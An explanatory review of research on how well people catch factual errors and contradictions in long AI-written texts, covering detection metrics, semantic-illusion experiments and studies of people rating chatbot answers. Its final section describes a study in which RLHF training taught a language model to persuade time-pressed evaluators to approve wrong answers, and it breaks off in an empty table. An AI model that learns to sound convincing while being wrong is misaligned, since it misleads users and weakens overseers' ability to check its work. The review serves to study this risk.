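# How well people detect factual errors and inconsistencies in long AI-generated texts

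## What counts as an error and how detection is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write document summaries, answers of several paragraphs, and research reports, which are long, cited texts based on searches of many sources. The prose is usually fluent, but some of the statements are wrong or unsupported. Researchers often call such statements hallucinations. People often have to find them, whether as readers, editors, peer reviewers, or annotators, whom researchers pay or ask to label errors in a text. Annotators range from crowd workers on online marketplaces to vetted freelancers and subject experts. Researchers have used quite different methods to measure how many errors these people catch, and the resulting figures mean little unless we know what counted as an error and how the researchers knew the errors were there.

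### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers judge generated text by its faithfulness and its factuality, and a sentence can meet one standard but not the other. A summary is faithful if its source document supports everything in it, and a statement is factual if it is true, whatever the source says. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a source text reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary says that it landed on Ryugu. The asteroid was Ryugu, but the source never names it, so the statement is factual but unfaithful. If the summary had said "Bennu", a different asteroid, the statement would have been neither factual nor faithful. A summary can also be faithful but not factual if it repeats a mistake in its source.

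Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the article, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add material from elsewhere. They held that an addition is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. In the systems they tested, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reported that much of the unsupported content in summaries was true. Both studies tested systems that are now obsolete, but the distinction is still in use.

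A checker who has the source can judge faithfulness without knowing the subject, but judging factuality takes outside knowledge. That knowledge can interfere with a faithfulness check, because a true addition does not look like an error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found this pattern in four language models from 2024. The errors the models missed most often were additions that were true but unsupported by the source. When annotators replaced such additions with false ones of the same kind, the detection rate was 88.1%. People who know the subject could plausibly miss true additions too.

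Research reports are a harder case because they have no single source. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepFact* that checking a report against its cited pages is too narrow, because some claims carry no citation and a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They instead check each claim against the wider literature, so they are testing factuality.

### Types of error

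*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition from earlier work under which a statement in a summary is an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source neither states it, strongly implies it nor logically entails it. The second type is an unsupported claim. Peisakhovsky and colleagues illustrate contradiction with a text on Apollo 11 that gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39, and puts the Moon landing four days after the launch on 16 July 1969. The summary says both men were 39 and landed on 16 July. Some annotation schemes record which type an error is. In *FEQA* (2020), crowd workers had to say whether the information in an unfaithful sentence was absent from the source or contradicted it.

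A contradiction can involve more than a single word. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted errors by what is wrong: the relation, the people or things involved, the circumstances such as date and place, a pronoun with no clear referent, or the link between two statements. In the source passage for one of their examples, scientists sequence the DNA of Ebola, identify possible vaccines and then run successful trials, but the summary puts the trials before the sequencing. Every step in the summary comes from the source, so a reader who checks the facts one by one could miss the error.

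A text can also contradict itself. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term "self-contradictory" for two sentences from the same model that conflict in their context. A reader can find such an error without checking a source, but has to remember the first sentence when reading the second, which may come many pages later.

References can introduce two more types of error. The first is a fabricated reference, which points to a work that does not exist. *GhostCite* (2026) gives "ghost citations" as the common term for these, and a search will usually expose them. The second is a real reference that does not support the claim it is attached to, which the checker has to open and read to detect. A study can easily test for one type and overlook the other. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026)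 notes that earlier benchmarks for research reports checked whether a cited page supported the claim but never whether the web address existed. It also relays results from one of those benchmarks, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

Distortion by emphasis or omission is the hardest type to define. Every sentence can be supported while the whole misleads, as when a report gives a drug trial's benefit and leaves out the side effects. Huang and colleagues include some related errors, such as dropped qualifiers and findings wrongly extended from one field to another. Pure omission falls outside most definitions, because a checker who judges statements one at a time has no statement to mark. Peisakhovsky and colleagues explicitly excluded it, so when the language models they tested flagged omissions,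 the researchers counted those flags as mistakes. A study with a broader definition might have counted some of them as correct detections.

### Scoring a checker

Researchers score a checker against reference labels, which they treat as correct. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, each a short statement that a person can check on its own, and four are wrong. A checker flags three of the wrong claims and three correct ones. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here three out of four, or 75%. The miss rate is the share it misses, 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, here three out of 36, or about 8%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here three out of six, or 50%.

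Plain accuracy, the share of all claims that a checker labels correctly, is a poor guide when errors are rare. Suppose 4 of a text's 40 claims are wrong, and a checker flags 6 claims, including 3 of the wrong ones. The checker labels 36 claims correctly and scores 90%, but so does a person who flags nothing. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of wrong claims that are flagged with the share of correct claims that are left unflagged. For this checker, those shares are 75% and about 92%, which average to roughly 83%. A person who flags nothing, or who flags everything, gets 0% on one group and 100% on the other, which averages to 50%.

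### Two ways to know how many errors there are

All of these measures except precision require a complete list of the errors in the text, and even precision requires judging whether each flag is correct. In the example the list was given, but for a real text somebody has to compile it, and the errors one checker misses remain unknown until somebody else finds them. Researchers either plant the errors themselves or combine the findings of several checkers.

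A planted error is one that the researcher inserts on purpose. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields. Hidden among these were claims with known answers, which made up a quarter of all items. To make the false ones, the researchers altered genuine sentences from the reports to imitate mistakes they had seen real systems make, and confirmed each alteration by hand. Confirming that a change introduced an error takes far less work than verifying a claim from scratch. The specialists, working without help, labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

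Planted errors are biased because researchers choose them, and they may be cruder or subtler than the ones a system makes unprompted. Their frequency is also artificial. Huang and colleagues hid four unsupported claims for every supported one, so a specialist who rejected everything would have scored 80% if claims were simply marked as supported or not. The figure of 60.8% is evidence that these experts struggled with this set of claims, but it is not a miss rate for ordinary reports, in which most claims may well be right. The specialists also knew that full payment depended on hidden tests in the batch, which should have made them more watchful than usual. Some designs leave out correct material. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), two expert annotators saw only documents with a planted contradiction, and they overlooked some that the researchers confirmed as real on rereading.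 This design can reveal misses but cannot measure false alarms.

Pooling uses errors that a system really made. Several checkers read the same text, and the researcher treats everything that any of them found as the full list. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) did this for 96 AI-written summaries of short stories. It combined labels from freelancers who checked each sentence, three of the researchers, and other freelancers who judged possible errors suggested by a language model. The sentence-by-sentence labels marked 35 summaries as unfaithful, while the merged labels marked 60. Each procedure found errors that the other two had missed. The model's suggestions also led freelancers to accept errors that did not exist, which the researchers filtered out by hand. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found similar gaps in an older set of labelled summaries. After people judged new candidates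 proposed by a language model, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 summaries previously labelled consistent turned out to contain an error.

Pooling introduces a bias because an error that no annotator finds never enters the list. If claims 1 to 4 are the only errors in the 40-claim report, and annotator A flags claims 1 and 2 while annotator B flags claims 1 and 3, the pooled list holds three errors. Each annotator's recall measured against that list is 67%, but their true recall is 50%. If a third person then flags claim 4, that correct find is counted as a false alarm. Miss rates from pooled lists are therefore too low as long as the lists contain no false errors, and the size of the bias can't be determined from the lists alone.

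The overlap between two checkers gives a rough estimate of how many errors a text contains. George Pólya worked out the method for misprints in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Suppose a text has M errors and two proofreaders independently notice any given error with probabilities p and q. They should find about Mp and Mq errors, with about Mpq in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives M. So if the proofreaders found a and b errors, with c in common, the total is about ab/c and the number both missed is about (a − c)(b − c)/c (Weisstein, *Proofreading Mistakes*, MathWorld). Annotators A and B found two errors each, with one in common, so the estimate is four errors in total and one that both missed, which happens to be exactly right.

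Pólya called the independence of the two probabilities an essential assumption, and it is doubtful for factual errors. The formula also treats every error as equally easy to find. When errors differ in difficulty, it underestimates how many remain, according to *Confidence in Page Algorithm* from Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that corrects scanned books. For example, suppose a text contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and two checkers each catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds about 50 errors, and about 41 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates 61 errors in total and two undetected, when 41 actually remain.

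### Agreement between annotators

Many studies have no planted errors and no large pool. They report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same label, and treat high agreement as a sign that the labels are right. Raw agreement flatters annotators when errors are rare, since they will mostly agree on the correct claims whatever they do. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, give the general form:

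κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each flagged items at random at their own rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The counts for annotators A and B are as follows.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
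| A flags | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A does not flag | 1 | 37 | 38 |
| Total | 2 | 38 | 40 |

Two annotators agree on 38 of 40 claims, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.95. Each flags 5% of the claims. By chance, both would flag the same claim with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would leave it unflagged with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.905. Kappa is then 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47, which means their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect. Vanbelle and colleagues also describe a version of kappa that fixes pₑ at 0.5, as if each label were a coin flip. This version gives 0.90 for the same data, so a kappa is hard to interpret without its formula.

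If both annotators instead flag only claim 1, they agree on all 40 claims and kappa is 1, but they have missed three of the four errors. The earlier pair had a mediocre kappa but found three errors between them. Pólya's estimate also fails here, because it puts the total at one error and the undetected errors at zero. Kappa measures whether annotators give the same labels, so annotators who overlook the same errors still count as agreeing. Huang and colleagues make this objection to using agreement as a stand-in for correctness. Subbiah and colleagues ran into the problem in practice when their sentence-by-sentence labels had a kappa of 0.85 but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

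### Kinds of evidence

In reading experiments, people read an ordinary text with a planted contradiction, and researchers record whether they notice it. These experiments show what people notice with no instruction, or only a general one, to look for errors. In judgement experiments, people see an AI system's answer, which may be wrong, and decide whether to accept it, so the result shows whether an error changes their decision. Annotation studies ask people to search for errors in text that an AI system actually produced. They come closest to professional checking, but they carry the bias of pooled lists. Only planted errors give a miss rate with a known denominator, and that rate applies to the kinds of error the researcher planted.

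Audits of published texts examine the errors that got through. *GhostCite*, for instance, covers 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025. An audit can establish how common invalid references are in print and whether their number is growing. It cannot establish what share of errors authors, reviewers and editors miss, because nobody recorded the errors they caught before publication. Newsroom cases are fewer but more detailed. They can show at which step an editor missed an error, but they come to light only when somebody notices the error, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

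## Contradictions and distortions that readers miss in ordinary text

Psychologists began planting errors in short texts decades before AI could write such texts, because the errors readers overlook help explain how people understand language. Most of the texts are between one sentence and three paragraphs long, and the researchers usually chose errors they expected people to miss. The experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers can change one feature of the text or task at a time. As with other planted errors, the miss rates do not apply to long AI-written reports, which also give the checker far more to read.

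### Semantic illusions

Most people say "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" In the Bible, Noah takes the animals, and most of the people who say "two" know this. Psychologists call the error the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson first described in 1981. It is a type of semantic illusion, in which a reader accepts a wrong word that is close in meaning to the right one.

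*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews early work by Erickson and Mattson, who told participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Across four questions like "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" (it was Noah), participants who knew the facts still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. The rate fell to 26.5% when participants judged statements as true or false instead.

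Speckmann and Unkelbach then repeated the test in four experiments with 914 participants. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong word. Every question included the option to say that it could not be answered. In the first experiment, German students accepted 49% of the distorted questions. In the second, American online workers accepted slightly more than half. The researchers then asked the online workers directly for each fact, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. Leaving out the questions whose facts a participant did not know lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

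In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tested whether people notice a slip in a question but politely answer the question they think the researcher meant. They told some participants to overlook such slips and others to take every question literally. If people were noticing the slips and passing over them, overlooking them should have been the harder task. Instead, participants told to overlook the slips were faster and made fewer mistakes.

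Lack of effort also explains little of why readers miss distortions. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students 30 cents for each correct answer and took away 30 cents for each wrong one. In two experiments with 613 students, those without incentives accepted an average of 8.9 of the 20 distorted questions, and those with the highest incentives accepted 7.8. The number of distortions students correctly identified hardly changed. They chose "don't know" more often, which carried no penalty, so the money seems to have made them more cautious but no better at seeing errors.

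The Moses illusion is robust, but how often people fall for it depends heavily on the material. Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates experiments from 1981 to 2001, with rates from about 9% to 52%.

### Contradictions within a text

Unlike a semantic illusion, which conflicts with something the reader already knows, a self-contradictory text contains both of the conflicting statements. Researchers use such texts to study comprehension monitoring, which is keeping track of whether one understands what one reads. They hide a contradiction in a text and take a reader's failure to notice it as a sign that monitoring has failed.

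Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students short texts on the Black Death, currency devaluation, and media politics. They told the students to search for contradictions, worked through a practice text with them, and let them read at their own pace. The contradiction was always between the last two sentences. In the text on politics, one sentence reports unexplained swings in party affiliation and voters' preferences, and the next offers an explanation for "this stability in the opinions of the electorate".

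Some students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, and others read it after two introductory paragraphs. The researchers also varied the wording. In one version, a phrase such as "this stability" referred to the contradicting claim as if the text had already established it. In the other, the last sentence presented the claim as new information, ending with "thus stabilizing political opinions". The table shows how many of the 47 students in each condition missed the contradiction.

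| Wording of the contradicting claim | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| As something already established | 5 (11%) | 17 (36%) |
| As new information | 15 (32%) | 29 (62%) |

On texts without a contradiction, the rate of false reports was 30% for three paragraphs and 17% for one, so the students who read three paragraphs were not simply more reluctant to report problems. However, a longer text also gives more opportunities for a false report.

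After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues called it an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed a contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4. In the hardest condition, 24 of the 29 students who missed the contradiction gave a 3 or 4, as did 16 of the 18 who found it. Readers' sense of having understood the text was therefore almost no guide to whether they had caught the error. Carelessness in a few students does not seem to explain the illusions, because they were distributed among the students about as expected by chance. This is a weak test, though, because each student read only two contradictory texts.

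Before this experiment, Glenberg and colleagues had run two unpublished studies with a 1,600-word text, which is closer to the length of a short AI-written report. The text introduced size constancy, the fact that objects seem to keep their size as they move away from us, and a sentence in a late passage contradicted a conclusion that followed from earlier passages. Nobody told the readers to look for contradictions, but they could reread as much as they liked. In the first study, 92% of the 24 readers said they were fairly or very certain that they understood the contradictory passage. In the second, the figure was 95%, and in interviews afterwards no reader reported having noticed the contradiction and kept quiet about it. However, only 63% and 47% of the readers in the second study had been confident that they understood the two earlier passages, so many of them may not have understood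 enough of the text to see the conflict.

*Text validation* provides more evidence that readers can know the relevant facts and still miss inconsistencies. Readers judged whether sentences were consistent with the text and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, readers did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. This suggests that readers in the judgement task had taken in the earlier detail but failed to use it.

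### Why readers overlook them

The leading explanation of the Moses illusion is partial matching, which Reder and her colleagues proposed. Words in the question such as "animals" and "Ark" call up the story of the flood from memory. The reader compares the question only roughly with that story and accepts it once enough of it fits. Moses fits well enough because he is a male leader from the Bible, so the reader goes on to retrieve the number. If this explanation is right, readers should notice the error when the name fits badly, and the illusion did disappear when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon.

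Partial matching also explains why an error is harder to see when it suits the topic. In 1993 experiments listed in Büttner's table, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. Between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, and between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. A plane crash brings many deaths to mind, so a question about burial seems natural. In another version, people had to say where to bury "the surviving dead", and only 23% objected to the contradiction. The word "dead" fits a question about burial so well that few people checked it against "surviving".

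Partial matching describes how readers compare a sentence with what they know, while Walter Kintsch's construction-integration model describes how they combine the sentences of a text. Richter and Singer (2017) explain the model's two phases. During construction, each phrase activates related ideas, including irrelevant ones. During integration, activation builds up in the ideas that have the most connections to one another, and the reader carries a few of the most active ones forward to the next phrase. Poorly connected ideas drop out. Dropping these ideas usually helps by clearing away stray associations, but a statement that conflicts with the rest of a text may also be poorly connected to it, and the reader may lose it too.

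In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch found that many people failed to notice contradictory statements in brief paragraphs. In a recall test afterwards, those who had missed the contradiction often remembered only one of the two statements or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with a model of reading comprehension. They assumed that such readers comprehend normally but give too much weight to their overall interpretation of the text or to their prior beliefs. The simulation shows that this assumption is enough to produce the failures, but other assumptions might produce them too.

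To notice a contradiction, a reader must have both statements in memory or in view and compare them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* describes experiments on whether schoolchildren fail to store both statements or fail to compare the ones they have stored. Storage was hardly the problem for the adults in the study by Glenberg and colleagues, because they could look back at the text at any time.

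Glenberg and colleagues argue that wording determines whether readers compare a claim with earlier text. A phrase such as "this stability" makes readers look back for the stability it refers to, and they notice the conflict when they find reports of change instead. When the same claim appears as new information, readers have no reason to look for an earlier counterpart, so they add it to what they have already read. Glenberg and colleagues also argue that introductory paragraphs make contradictions harder to notice, because these paragraphs supply more ideas that readers can connect to the new claim without returning to the sentence it contradicts.

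The sentences in the main experiment were always next to each other, so the experiment shows the effect of surrounding text, not distance. The contradiction in the 1,600-word text depended on material further back, but the task and the kind of contradiction were also different. Distance probably makes contradictions harder to find, but these results don't show by how much.

Readers may also miss errors because they take ease of reading as a sign that a text has no problems. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that people assume they understand a text until they run into a difficulty, such as an unfamiliar technical term. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) similarly describes the feeling of understanding as an inference that can be wrong. A fluent text with familiar words gives readers few reasons to stop and check.

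Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2008), printed questions in fonts that were easy or hard to read. The hard font helped people detect distorted questions, but it also lowered the share of correct answers to undistorted ones, so people seem to have become warier of their first thought in general. That tradeoff is bad for someone checking text that is mostly correct.

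People also judge statements they have met before to be truer than new ones, which psychologists call the truth effect. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process and people mistake that ease for truth. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, had people process largely unfamiliar claims as questions, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. An AI-written report that repeats a wrong figure in its summary, body and conclusion might be more convincing for the same reason, although the experiments used single sentences.

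Readers do have some awareness of the errors they accept. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) asked 100 people to answer trivia questions quickly and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 90 for correct answers to sound questions and 72 for wrong answers to distorted ones. This is compatible with the proposal in *Text validation* that a passive check during reading can register a conflict that the reader does not reliably become aware of. But people who answered wrongly were more confident on the questions that fooled the most people.

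### What raises detection

Readers still miss many errors after a general warning, as they did when Speckmann and Unkelbach told participants that some questions had no answer and when Glenberg and colleagues told students to search for contradictions. More specific instructions work better. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) asked Dutch participants whether questions were accurately phrased. In Büttner's table, the illusion rate was 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy and 32.9% when they balanced accuracy with speed. Warnings attached to AI answers are a different case, because people reading those answers usually have a question of their own to settle.

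People also catch more distortions when they have no other task. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) had some people look only for distorted questions and others look for them while also answering the questions. The first group responded correctly to 62% of the distorted questions and the second to 40%. Büttner notes that part of the difference may be a shift in bias, with people readier to reject any question, including sound ones. Even so, the result suggests that someone who reads a report to learn from it will catch fewer errors than someone who reads it only to check it.

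Readers are also more likely to miss a false detail in a passing remark than in the main claim of a sentence. Brédart and Modolo (1988) asked French speakers to verify statements. Participants accepted 9.2% of the false statements when the wrong name was in the opening phrase, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and 34.1% when the opening phrase emphasised something else. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs, such as a statement that doctors let blood with rats instead of leeches. People found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses, which readers tend to treat as background.

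Prior knowledge helps only a little. Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts before the test. Participants then answered more quickly and accurately overall, but their illusion rate on distorted questions was 31%, against 35% for questions whose facts they had not studied. Expertise may help more. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) examined whether people overlook errors in their own field, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite it as evidence that expertise reduces the illusion. Even so, the PhD-level specialists in the *DeepFact* study mislabelled many of the hidden claims from their own fields.

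Beucler and colleagues measured the effect of extra time. Participants first answered within five seconds while memorising a pattern of crosses, which left little capacity for reflection. They then saw the question again with no time limit. They correctly rejected 20.4% of the distorted questions at first and 35.9% after reflection. In a second experiment, with a four-second limit and a harder pattern, the figures were 13.3% and 34.4%. Extra time helped, but people still failed on almost two thirds of the distorted questions. About half of the eventual successes in the first experiment were already correct in the rushed round, so some people noticed the wrong word almost immediately. Anyone who reread the question with the same rough match in mind could easily accept it again.

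Participants also caught a larger share of distorted questions when researchers made such questions more common. In the experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach and by Beucler and colleagues, half of the questions were distorted, and participants knew that such questions would appear. But a person reading an AI-written report may go through many correct statements before reaching a wrong one.

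## Experiments in which people judge AI answers containing errors

In most judgement experiments, participants rate the accuracy or credibility of answers that were written by an AI system or made to look as if they were. This is closer to everyday chatbot use than answering a trick question about Moses, although most of the answers are no longer than a paragraph or two.

### Subtle errors, gross errors and warnings

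In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested 419 American adults recruited through the online platform Prolific. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and had GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, write three answers to each. One answer was accurate, which the researchers checked by hand, one contained a minor fabrication meant to be missed in a quick reading, and one contained a major fabrication. For a question about what colour the Sun is when seen from space, the accurate answer said that it looks white. The answer with the minor fabrication said that it looks pale violet because there is no atmosphere, and the one with the major fabrication said that it looks neon green and that space agencies had kept this secret.

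Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The median session lasted just under 16 minutes, or less than a minute per answer.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fabrications detected | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrications detected | 48% | 57% |
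| Mean rating of accurate answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Mean rating of minor fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Mean rating of major fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Without a warning, people missed about three quarters of the minor fabrications and half of the major ones. They had some doubts about the minor fabrications, which they rated well below the accurate answers. But the average rating for minor fabrications was still above the middle of the scale, so these doubts were usually too weak for people to call the answer inaccurate. People recognised 72% of the accurate answers as accurate, so they wrongly called at most 28% of them inaccurate.

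The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of fabrication and left the ratings of accurate answers unchanged. This is better than the result from hard-to-read fonts, which made people warier of sound questions too. But the effect was small. Nahar and colleagues report partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. For the warning, it was 0.01 on minor fabrications and 0.02 on major ones, compared with 0.59 for the difference between accurate answers, minor fabrications and major fabrications.

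Participants could also click buttons to like, dislike or share each answer. They liked 71% of the accurate answers, 52% of those with minor fabrications and 34% of those with major ones. The warning raised the percentage of answers they disliked from 27% to 31%, but it had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared answers.

These rates come from fairly attentive people. Nahar and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or finished within eight minutes, and even the group without a warning had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which is a hint that some answers are inaccurate. A person who asks a chatbot for help with something else gets no such hint. On the other hand, some of the apparent misses may have been correct judgments. The researchers treated a fabricated answer as false if two language models agreed that it did not imply the accurate one, but a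 true answer can also pass that test if it says something different.

### Chatbot, encyclopedia and forum

The same error may be easier or harder to notice depending on how the answer is presented. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received short answers to general questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died on the Titanic. Some read the answers on a page that looked like Wikipedia, some watched a recording of ChatGPT typing them out, and some listened to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The content was the same in all three formats, and half of the answers were accurate. In the first experiment, each inaccurate answer contained two to four errors, some of which a careful reader could find without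 outside knowledge. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises to avoid being noticed when meeting a wolf.

Participants then rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. Anderl and colleagues measured detection by the gap between the ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers, so they could not report a miss rate. The gap was significantly smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia in both experiments. It was also smaller for the typed chatbot than for the encyclopedia in both, but the difference was significant only in the second (p = 0.029, against p = 0.212 in the first). The abstract states that people detected errors better in static text than with either kind of assistant, which is a firmer claim than the chatbot results support. The effects were modest, with a partial eta squared for the interaction between format and accuracy of 0.03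 in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second.

Ease of understanding does not explain the difference. Participants found the chatbot's text about as easy to understand as the encyclopedia's. They found the voice assistant harder to understand than either, yet rated its answers more credible than the encyclopedia's. Both assistants gave participants a stronger sense of interacting with an intelligent being than the encyclopedia did. People who felt this more strongly also found the answers more credible, but the researchers did not manipulate the feeling, so it may not be the cause. A simpler possible explanation for the chatbot is that participants saw a recording of its text being typed, which set their reading pace, whereas they could read the encyclopedia page at their own speed.

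In the second experiment, Anderl and colleagues removed the brand names for half of the participants, which made no difference. Participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy overall than chatbots or voice assistants, but they gave higher credibility ratings to the specific answers from chatbots and voice assistants.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a larger effect with static screenshots, so the pace of typing can't be the only explanation. Their 405 Polish participants, mostly women and many of them students, rated the credibility of four short health texts from 1 to 5. Two texts were true, one promoted drinking one's own urine as a therapy, and one claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four texts in one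 format, either an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post.

Format did not significantly affect ratings of the true texts, which averaged between 3.1 and 3.2 in every version. The false texts averaged 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The difference between the article and the ChatGPT conversation was a little under half a standard deviation, and the interaction between format and truth had a partial eta squared of 0.07, which the researchers call a medium effect. People who often used language models were no better or worse at judging the texts than people who rarely did.

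Since people did worse with the forum post than with the chatbot, the effect can't be specific to AI. It may not be specific to conversation either. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post had voting controls and a username that suggested medical expertise, which gives people a reason to believe a text in any format. After assigning people to formats at random, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero excluded 49 who misremembered which format they had seen, so the three groups may no longer have been fully comparable. The study used only two false texts, so a peculiarity of either one could account for much of the result.

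### Length, references and a confident tone

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three people evaluate complete, unedited answers from the 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's LeChat. On a question about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed, LeChat wrote 386 words, ChatGPT and DeepSeek a little over 900 each, and Gemini 1,551. The evaluators did not know which chatbot had written which answer. They worked through three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 questions in separate months, and two other researchers then analysed their scores and comments.

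According to this analysis, the evaluators treated length and the number of references as signs of quality. They rated answers as clear and credible even when the cited sources were weak, irrelevant or impossible to open. They also asked for more detail even when an answer was already complete, and they seldom objected to irrelevant material. One answer about a trip to Japan in mid-May recommended three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would mostly be over.

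In the third round, the researchers asked the chatbots about things that do not exist. When asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education, LeChat described its adoption in May 2025. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but went on to list changes that UNESCO had supposedly made. None of the three evaluators reported this as a problem, perhaps because the correct opening made the rest seem reliable.

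The study is weak evidence for a general rule, however. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and their colleagues decided what counted as an error. Oliveira and colleagues give no detection rate. Answer length also varied with the chatbot and the content, so the evaluators may have been responding to something other than length. Their standards shifted, and they sometimes marked down answers that were correct and well sourced. The study is useful mainly for its examples, which show how readers can miss an error in an answer of several hundred words even when they know the purpose is to find errors. Oliveira and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that longer answers and phrases such as "I am sure" increased people's trust, even when the longer answers were less accurate.

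A confident tone may have a similar effect on people whose job is to rate answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive. It cites other studies as evidence that flattery and wordiness have the same effect.

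### Training on human approval

Such preferences can also affect the models themselves, because developers use people's judgements to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve wrong answers that sound right, this training could teach a model to sound right without making it more accurate.

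Wen and colleagues tested this by showing people answers from the same model before and after RLHF. The questions were about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people had already established the right answer without a time limit. The 35 evaluators were freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to read the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and decide which option was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

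Reading the whole passage in that time would require a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute, so the evaluators had to find the relevant part quickly or rely on the argument.

Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two answers and pick the better one. A third experiment used programming problems. The training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers and how often their judgements were wrong overall.

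| | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
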